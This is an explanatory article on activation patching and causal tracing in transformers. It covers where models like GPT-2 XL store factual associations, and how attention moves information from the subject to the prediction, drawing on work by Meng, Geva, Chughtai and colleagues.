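# Localising factual associations and indirect-object circuits in transformers with causal tracing and activation patching

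## What does it mean to localise a computation in a transformer?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves the intermediate values it computes (its *activations*), copies one of them into a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Most of this work concerns language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), copying a single activation at the word "Tower" from a run about the Eiffel Tower into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the prediction from Rome to Paris. That activation evidently has something to do with which landmark the sentence is about, but it is difficult to determine how much more one can conclude.

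The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes localisation, the search for the components responsible for a particular function, as a basic goal of the field. Later work followed the pattern of two studies. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where a model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the parts a model uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. Both studied models from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 family, which are much smaller than current systems. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-2 small has 117 million.

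### The parts of the model

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Meng and colleagues show this prompt as seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The last subject token is "le", the end of the building's name.

GPT-2 is a *transformer*, a stack of identically built layers. For each token position it maintains a running vector, the *residual stream*. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Meng and colleagues express this as a sum. Let $x_{i,l}$ be the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. If the layer's attention contributes $a_{i,l}$ and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part) contributes $m_{i,l}$, then

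$$x_{i,l} = x_{i,l-1} + a_{i,l} + m_{i,l}.$$

Attention moves information between positions. Its contribution at position $i$ depends only on the states at positions 1 to $i$. Each layer contains several *attention heads* whose outputs are added together. A head assigns these positions weights that sum to one, then writes a transformed weighted average of their states into the current position. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9. The MLP uses only the vector at its own position, which it multiplies by one matrix, passes through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix.

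After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the state at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The model exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Seattle" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 3, the model gives "Seattle" about $e^3 \approx 20$ times the probability.

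GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so this short prompt produces 336 residual-stream states after the embeddings, and as many MLP outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all. Each of these states, outputs and heads is a *component* that a researcher can patch. Even without an experiment, the architecture limits where information about the subject can be. The position of "The" comes before the subject, so it can hold no information about the Space Needle. The model makes its prediction at "downtown", three positions after "le". MLPs cannot move information between positions, so attention heads must bring information about the subject to "downtown", in one step or several.

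### Facts and indirect objects

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the experimenter measures the probability the model assigns to the object.

An indirect-object sentence names two people, repeats one of them and should end with the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject, whose first and second mentions are labelled S1 and S2. END is the final position, here the word "to". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. On more than 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference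 was 3.56 logits. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

The two tasks differ in where the answer comes from. The model has to select and copy "Mary" from the prompt, but "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's *weights*, the parameters fixed during training.

### Three runs and a score

A patching experiment compares three runs of the same model.

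1. In the *clean run* the researcher feeds in the original prompt and saves the activations. GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle".
2. In the *corrupted run* the researcher spoils the part of the input that determines the answer. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, here "Space", "Need" and "le". Zhang and Nanda recommend a swap for a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.
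3. In the *patched run* the researcher feeds in the corrupted input again but overwrites one component, say the residual stream at "le" after layer 20, with its value from the clean run. Every later computation then proceeds from that value without further interference.

Repeating the third run for each component gives a map of the model. The map depends on the corruption and on how the output is measured. Copying in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests something else. The map also covers only what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that make the answer a country, since both prompts need those equally.

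Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability in the run with clean state $h$ restored. Meng and colleagues define

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

The total effect is the damage the corruption does. The indirect effect is the part of that damage that restoring one state undoes while the subject stays corrupted.

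Other studies put the logit difference (LD), the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's, in place of the probability. Zhang and Nanda then normalise it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean performance. In an invented example, "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 3 logits in the clean run. Corruption lowers the difference to −1, so the model prefers "Paris". Restoring the clean state at "le" raises it to 2. The total effect is 3 − (−1) = 4 logits, the indirect effect is 2 − (−1) = 3 logits, and the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

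The scores of different components are not shares of a whole, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the fact is stored at that location. The residual stream at "le" is nearly the same vector after layer 20 as after layer 21, so both may score 0.75. Components that make the right answer less likely can score below zero.

### Where the method and its names come from

The total and indirect effects come from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that studies how a cause produces its result through intermediate variables. Robins and Greenland formalised the decomposition in 1992, and Judea Pearl later called the effects "natural", as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its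 own effect on the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. The patched run has the same form, with the corrupted input corresponding to the untreated patient and the restored state to the aspirin.

The recipe is mostly a thought experiment for patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions under which other data can substitute for the missing observation. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They point out that networks don't have this problem, because one can run the same network on both inputs and set any intermediate state directly.

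They studied gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set a single neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". They treated attention heads the same way, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, an early sign that localisation might be possible.

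Pearl also defines a *direct* effect, the change in the output when the input changes but the intermediate variable keeps its old value. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but generally not in nonlinear ones. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 models and found that the two effects nearly added up to the total, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. This need not hold for other tasks. Path patching is based on Pearl's notion of an effect along chosen paths. Wang and colleagues use it to separate a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

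A separate line of work developed the same operation to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced it as the *interchange intervention*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that a location $L_1$ inside the network holds the sum of the first two. The network is run on (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, but with the state of $L_1$ replaced by the one it takes on the input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network must now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the corresponding equality must hold for every other pair of inputs. A shift from 6 to 9 would count as a partial success if measured as an indirect effect, but it fails the interchange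 test because the algorithm predicts 12. *PLOT* (2026) still uses this test, reporting the fraction of input pairs on which the network's output agrees with the hypothesised algorithm's.

This operation has several names. Zhang and Nanda list activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as equivalents, and Heimersheim and Nanda add resample ablation. Some of these names also have narrower uses. Causal mediation analysis is the general framework for analysing effects, an interchange intervention is usually used with a hypothesised algorithm, and resample ablation means copying corrupted states into a clean run. "Causal tracing" is the most confusing name, because some authors use it for any restoration of clean states and others only for Meng and colleagues' procedure, which adds noise to the subject. Heimersheim and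 Nanda advise dropping the term, which is least confusing in the narrow sense. The run that supplies the copied state is usually called the "source", while authors variously call the run that receives it the "base", "destination" or "target".

### Carrying, computing and storing

If the residual stream at "le" scores highly in the middle layers, a researcher might say that the model's recall of the fact is localised there. This could mean three things, which differ greatly in strength.

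The weakest claim is that the state *carries* information about the Space Needle that later layers depend on. Patching supports this directly. A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, cannot establish it. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, an earlier transformer, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "elms" and "trees", and trained probes to detect which word entails the other. The probes succeeded at 34 of the 36 locations tested, so they did not show which copy of the information the model used. About 7 million interchange interventions at one of those locations did give evidence of use, but it was limited. The largest set of examples on which BERT behaved as the hypothesised algorithm predicts contained 98 of the 2,678 examples.

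Saying that a component *computes* the information is a stronger claim, because a state can carry an answer that earlier components worked out. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream at "downtown" after the last layer always scores exactly 1, since the logits depend on nothing else, but this doesn't show that the model looks up Seattle in its last layer. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that a clean state from layer $N$ already reflects clean versions of everything in the layers before it. Patching the output of a single head or MLP gives a more specific result, since that output is only what the one component added, but the component may still be passing on something it received.

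Meng and colleagues therefore ran a further test, in which they restored the clean state at a subject token while freezing the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. If the restored state no longer brings back "Seattle", the later MLPs still had to process it. Those MLPs had little left to contribute if the answer still comes back.

A claim about *storage* is a claim about the weights, which patching keeps the same in all three runs. When an MLP adds the decisive vector at "le", a natural guess is that its matrices hold the association between the Space Needle and Seattle. Meng and colleagues treat this guess as a hypothesis that needs a different kind of experiment. They rewrite the second matrix of one MLP so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, then check whether the model gives the new answer to rephrased prompts and whether other facts stay unchanged. Even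 a perfect result would show only that the matrix can hold the new association, since the old one might have been stored somewhere else.

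## Where does causal tracing place a factual association?

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject while it processes the last token of the subject's name. The token position and the role of the MLPs have held up fairly well in later work, but the exact layer varies between models and even with the wording of the prompt.

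### Restoring one state at a time

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits to a model's knowledge. They let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt and kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. Everything before the object became the new prompt. The sample therefore contains only facts that the model completes correctly, and the model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%.

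The noise added to the subject was Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and ten samples were drawn per prompt. The probability of the right answer fell to about 8.5% on average, and the reported average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The right answer probably keeps some probability because words like "is in downtown" still narrow the options to cities.

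They then restored clean residual-stream states one at a time, for every layer and token position, and averaged the indirect effects over the 1,000 prompts. Two regions stood out. The *late site* lies in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. An effect there is unavoidable, since the logits come from that position. The *early site* lies in the middle layers at the last subject token, and nobody had reported it before. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring a single vector undid nearly half of the damage, although the embeddings of all the subject tokens were still noisy. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the average probability after this restoration at 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points, so the location of the peak is more certain than its size.)

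Attention cannot look ahead, so the state at the early site, "le" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", depends only on "The Space Needle". It contains no information about whether the rest of the sentence will concern the building's city, height or architect. If this state already contains Seattle in some form, the model must have retrieved it as one of many things it associates with the building. But the state might only identify the building, with the retrieval happening in later layers. Restoring whole states can't distinguish between these possibilities.

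### Separating the MLPs from attention

Restoring a residual-stream state brings back every attention and MLP contribution up to that layer. Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to find out which contributions mattered.

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" takes this to mean that the decisive information builds up over many layers, and so restores ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below a chosen centre to five above it. Restoring MLP outputs this way raised the average probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the largest effect at the last subject token and a window centred on layer 17. Attention at the same token reached only 1.6 points. Attention was more important at the final token of the prompt, where its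 strongest window, centred on layer 32, raised the average probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

These numbers point to MLPs at the last subject token, but they locate the layer much less precisely than a single peak suggests. A window of ten layers covers more than a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48, and "layer 17" is shorthand for layers 13 to 22. Changing the window's width or the kind of noise can change the results. The best location also varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLPs separately for each prompt, the average probability after restoration was 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed window and 27.0% in the clean run.

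### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

The window experiment shows that supplying clean MLP outputs helps restore the answer, but it doesn't show how much processing the state at the last subject token has already undergone by a given layer. To test this, Meng and colleagues froze, or *severed*, the MLPs at that token, as mentioned earlier, so that restoring the state could not change their outputs. They then compared the indirect effects at each layer with those from ordinary tracing.

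In ordinary tracing, a clean state from a low layer can restore much of the correct answer's probability. When Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. They saw no such transition when they severed the attention modules instead.

The natural reading is that a low-layer state identifies the subject but does not yet contain the answer, which the middle MLPs add before the higher layers. This is the paper's best evidence that the MLPs compute something here, and that the state doesn't just carry an answer that was there from the start.

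The severed MLPs still add the vectors they produced for a noisy subject. A state restored at layer 3 has far more of these corrupted vectors added to it than a state restored at layer 30, which could explain some of the difference between low and high layers. The attention test partly addresses this concern, because frozen attention outputs are just as wrong and do not produce the same gap. However, attention has a small effect at this token to begin with, so its wrong outputs may also do less harm.

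### The localised factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed from these results that each MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream at the last subject token. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

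The hypothesis places a fact in MLP modules, at middle layers, and at the subject's last token. The experiments support the token position most directly, through the tracing of single states. The evidence for MLPs is the contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 points and the severing test. The evidence for the middle layers is the peak at layer 15 and the range over which severing the MLPs stops making a difference. Both identify a region rather than a single layer.

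Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, so they did not expect to find a single layer. They based this on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. If the conjecture is right, a sharp peak for a particular fact shows where training happened to put it, but another layer could have stored it equally well. None of the tracing experiments test this. Meng and colleagues tested it by writing new facts into one MLP with ROME, their editing method.

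### Is the last subject token special?

The result at the last subject token could be an artefact, because this is also the last token that receives noise, and restoring the last noised token might always work best. To check, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, which they attribute to the model losing part of its ability to read the relation. But the effects remained concentrated at the last subject token, so an artefact is unlikely.

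They also varied the noise. Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token embeddings gave effects large enough to trace. Uniform noise between plus and minus three standard deviations gave smaller but still traceable effects. Much weaker noise, with a standard deviation equal to that of the embeddings, barely lowered the probability of the right answer, so there was little for a restoration to recover.

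This pattern is an average, and some individual facts break it. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows". For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it is "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. When the prompt asks where Madame de Montesson died, GPT-2 XL seems to rely mainly on the title "Madame", which looks more like a guess that she was French than knowledge of her life. In another low-confidence case, no group of MLPs at the subject was decisive, and the model apparently used the word "performing" to guess that the person played the piano. The prompts with company names suggest that retrieval happens where the name becomes recognisable, which is usually but not always its last token. The other two suggest that a model can complete a prompt correctly without using a stored fact about the subject.

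In models like GPT-2, the last subject token is the first position at which the whole name is available, so the early site could just reflect one-way attention. Masked diffusion models offer a way to test this. They learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and their attention runs in both directions, so every subject token can draw on the full name and on the words after it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and compared them with two ordinary models of matching size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

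From a pool of 1,209 facts, they kept those that each model completed correctly with a single token. For the diffusion models, they appended eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one. Otherwise they followed the original procedure, with noise of three standard deviations and windows of ten layers for MLPs and attention. All four models showed an early site at the last subject token, due mainly to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers, and a late site dominated by attention. One-way attention can't be the whole explanation for the early site, since the diffusion models have it too. LLaDA is stronger evidence for this than Dream, because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers initialised it with the weights of Qwen2.5, from which it may have inherited the location.

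The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo express each effect as a percentage of the damage done by the noise. For the third of facts about which each model was most confident, the peak was 86% in LLaMA-3 and 31% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen2.5 and 53% in Dream. The gap remained for facts to which both models in a pair assigned similar probabilities. They conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Alternatively, the measurement may work less well in these models. With attention in both directions, noise from the subject also reaches the states of the words that follow it, and from there it can flow back into the restored position in later layers, which one-way attention prevents.

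Park and Jo checked the location in the two diffusion models with other methods. They set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. It fell most at largely the same layers that had the highest tracing scores, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. A gradient-based score, which estimates the contribution of each MLP output without any intervention, also agreed with tracing, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.98. Meng and colleagues had less success with a related technique, integrated gradients, which produced scattered maps of GPT-2 XL's states that revealed neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two gradient methods differ and Park and Jo averaged theirs over many facts.

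### Which layers, in which models?

Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium and Large, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. All four showed strong MLP effects at the last subject token, though the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the effect of attention in the first layers at that token was also more visible than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that shallower models simply have to combine the words of a name within a layer or two. Park and Jo found a similar secondary attention effect in early layers of Qwen2.5 and Dream.

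For more recent models, most of the evidence comes from papers on knowledge editing, which use tracing to decide which layers to modify. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers ran 100 CounterFact prompts through each model with the original noise level, and kept a prompt if the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by more than one percentage point. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect for that prompt, so a value of 1 means that restoring one state recovered all of the lost probability. The table gives the results for residual-stream states at the last subject token.

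| Model | Layers | Prompts kept | Peak layer | Effect at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, base | 32 | 52 | 11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 51 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 62 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 58 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 48 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 41 | 14 | 1.12 |

The last subject token has a clear effect in all six models. This effect peaks about a third of the way through the network in GPT-2 XL and at a similar depth in OLMo2. In Llama-3.1 it peaks an eighth of the way through, so "middle layers" is a poor description of that model.

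In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, the effect is about 0.7 or more at every layer from 8 to 17, so the profile is very broad as well as high, although Kwon and colleagues read the Qwen3 figures as the sharpest concentration of factual recall among the three models. The height may come partly from dividing by the drop in probability that the noise causes, which can be small. If noise lowers the probability of an answer from 5% to 3%, and restoring one state raises it to 7%, the effect is 4/2 = 2, and this prompt counts as much in the average as one on which the model was nearly certain. With 41 prompts, a few such cases could push the average above 1. Park and Jo excluded facts with clean probabilities below 10% when they compared models at matched confidence, because the ratio becomes unstable there.

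The apparent move from layer 8 to layer 14 during instruction tuning reflects a gain in the later layers' influence, with no obvious loss in the earlier ones. Both layers already scored highly in the base model, at 0.83 for layer 8 and 0.70 for layer 14. In the tuned model, layer 8 is almost unchanged at 0.81, while layer 14 has risen to 1.11. The two versions were measured on somewhat different sets of prompts. The other two models hardly changed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) likewise found almost the same map before and after instruction tuning in Llama-3.1-8B, using a different method that patched hidden states between true and false statements about cities. In that design the answer is part of the statement, so the model may be checking a fact, whereas Kwon and colleagues had it recall one.

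Kwon and colleagues restored whole states, so their results can't show whether MLPs or attention are responsible. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They repeated the full set of experiments, including the windows of ten MLP or attention outputs and the severing test. The difference between severing the MLPs and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10. This fits the claim that MLP computation at the last subject token matters, and again places that computation in the first half of the network.

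### The same fact in different words

If tracing finds where a model keeps a fact, the answer should not depend much on how the prompt phrases it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried a few rephrasings on GPT-2 XL to demonstrate a tool for inspecting and editing models. They report the layer that tracing picked out for each prompt:

| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
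| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

These are single prompts, chosen to illustrate a tool, and Benz and colleagues say that the variation needs proper study. They saw similar patterns for other facts. The layers mostly fall in the same part of the network, and the spread from 12 to 20 would fit inside one of Meng and colleagues' ten-layer windows. Neighbouring residual-stream states are very similar, so small differences can decide which one ranks highest. Benz and colleagues conclude that tracing may be unsuitable for choosing a single layer,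 which seems right. They also report a result outside the 12 to 20 range, with tracing pointing to layer 7 for "Elon Musk was born in".

The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so in the clean runs GPT-2 XL computes exactly the same states and MLP outputs at these tokens. Any information it retrieves about the tower there is also the same. If both peaks lie at the subject, the difference between layer 16 and layer 20 must come from the random noise or from how the model uses the subject's state at later words. The peak layer therefore depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the stored fact, including how strongly the other words suggest the answer without the subject.

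Benz and colleagues found a hint of this last effect in the Space Needle prompts. They multiplied residual-stream states by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. For the two prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3, long before the layers identified by tracing. When "downtown" came at the start of the sentence, "Seattle" did not appear early. They suspect that the model associates "downtown" directly with "Seattle", largely independently of the Space Needle.

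Some knowledge isn't attached to a named subject. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied causal tracing to prompts asking for the current year, using four sets of worked examples phrased both as questions and as sentences to continue. No layer or token position was consistently important across the four sets. These prompts have no named subject like "Space Needle", so there may be no single token at which the model could retrieve the answer.

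## How does a fact travel from the subject to the prediction?

Causal tracing found an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. Attention has to connect the two. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this connection by blocking it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, the study used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

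### Cutting the connection

Their method, *attention knockout*, stops one position from reading another. A head computes its attention weights from scores. If $s_{rc}$ is the score that position $r$ gives to position $c$, the weight is

$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{c' \le r} e^{s_{rc'}}}.$$

Setting $s_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ in all heads of a layer makes this weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $c$ to $r$ in that layer. The other weights grow in proportion so that the total is still 1. If a head splits its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three positions, blocking the first changes the split to 0.6 and 0.4 over the other two.

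In knockout, the researcher runs the original prompt, not a corrupted one, with the block in place and measures the relative drop in the probability of the model's answer. Causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore the answer, whereas knockout finds transfers that are necessary for it. Blocking a single layer may have little effect, because the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a band of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the band through the network.

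Blocking the last position from reading the subject tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. Subject information arrived at the same layers whether the subject came first in the prompt or later, so word order alone doesn't explain this.

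The size of these effects depends partly on the first token of the prompt, because blocking attention to that position harms the prediction whatever word is there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest effect of blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but both peaks remained. Blocking attention across bands of 1 to 21 layers also produced the peaks in the same order, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers move this information.

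Another test on GPT-2 XL blocked all the subject tokens except one. The probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was blocked, and usually stayed intact when that token was the one left open. This supports the token position found by causal tracing, using a method that adds no noise.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva and colleagues infer that recall has three steps. Early MLPs first *enrich* the state at the last subject token with many attributes the model associates with the subject. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads there extract the attribute that matches the relation.

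To test for enrichment, they multiplied the state at the last subject token by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-ranked vocabulary tokens, and counted how many were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the network to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. After layer 40, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high share is therefore evidence that the state encodes words related to the subject, but not necessarily correct facts about it.

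Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at this token reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues about the role of MLPs, but gives the lower layers more importance than their tracing did.

To study the last step, Geva and colleagues examined what the attention in each layer adds to the last position. They counted an *extraction event* whenever the top-ranked token in this addition was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had at least one extraction event, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking the subject tokens cut the attention figure to 30.2%, and blocking the other words cut it to 31.5%. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so the heads don't simply copy the top-ranked token there.

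Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's states, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Early versions of the other tokens' states lowered it less, except for the initial embeddings, which gave a rate of only 5%. Using those tokens' states after one layer raised it to 59%. The words that express the relation seem to need much less processing than the subject.

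The heads may store some facts themselves. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens towards the answer, such as "iPod" towards "Apple". These mappings were spread over 150 heads. The analysis is approximate because it applies a head's weights to plain token embeddings, whereas the head's input in the model is the enriched state.

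Nearly a third of the prompts had no extraction event in any attention layer. This criterion is strict because it requires the answer to rank first in a single layer's output. The model could also reach its answer by adding up several weaker contributions, none of which ranks it first.

### An answer as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models mostly recall facts in this way. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, on 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They mainly used *direct logit attribution*, which calculates how much each component directly adds to each token's logit. This works because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, and the map from there to the logits is linear apart from a normalisation step. Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution by the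 token positions it came from.

They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- *Subject heads* read mainly from the subject and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* read mainly from words like "country" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- *Mixed heads* read from both and do some of each.
- The MLPs also promote many countries.

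This differs from the three-step account in how it explains the model's selection of the right attribute. Geva and colleagues describe the last position as using the relation to query the subject. In Pythia-2.8b, some subject heads promote "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended interpretably on the relation, all for facts about countries. On their account, the model predicts "Italy" mainly because both groups of components promote it, one because it is associated with the Colosseum and the other because it is a country.

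They call a mechanism *additive* if several components each directly raise the right answer's logit, their effects on the other tokens differ in kind, and their sum favours the right answer even if individual components do not. The invented numbers below illustrate this with the logits that each group adds for three possible continuations of the Colosseum prompt.

| Contribution | Italy | Spain | Rome |
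|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome", and either the relation heads or the MLPs would produce "Spain". Added together, their outputs favour "Italy" over "Spain" by 2.7 logits, which makes "Italy" about 15 times as probable. If we remove the subject heads and nothing else changes, this lead shrinks to 0.7 logits, but "Italy" is still ahead. The measured effect of removing a component also depends on which wrong answer we compare with "Italy". Removing the relation heads raises the lead over "Spain" from 2.7 to 3.0 logits, which makes these heads look slightly harmful, but it lowers the lead over "Rome" from 3.8 to 2.3, which makes them look useful.

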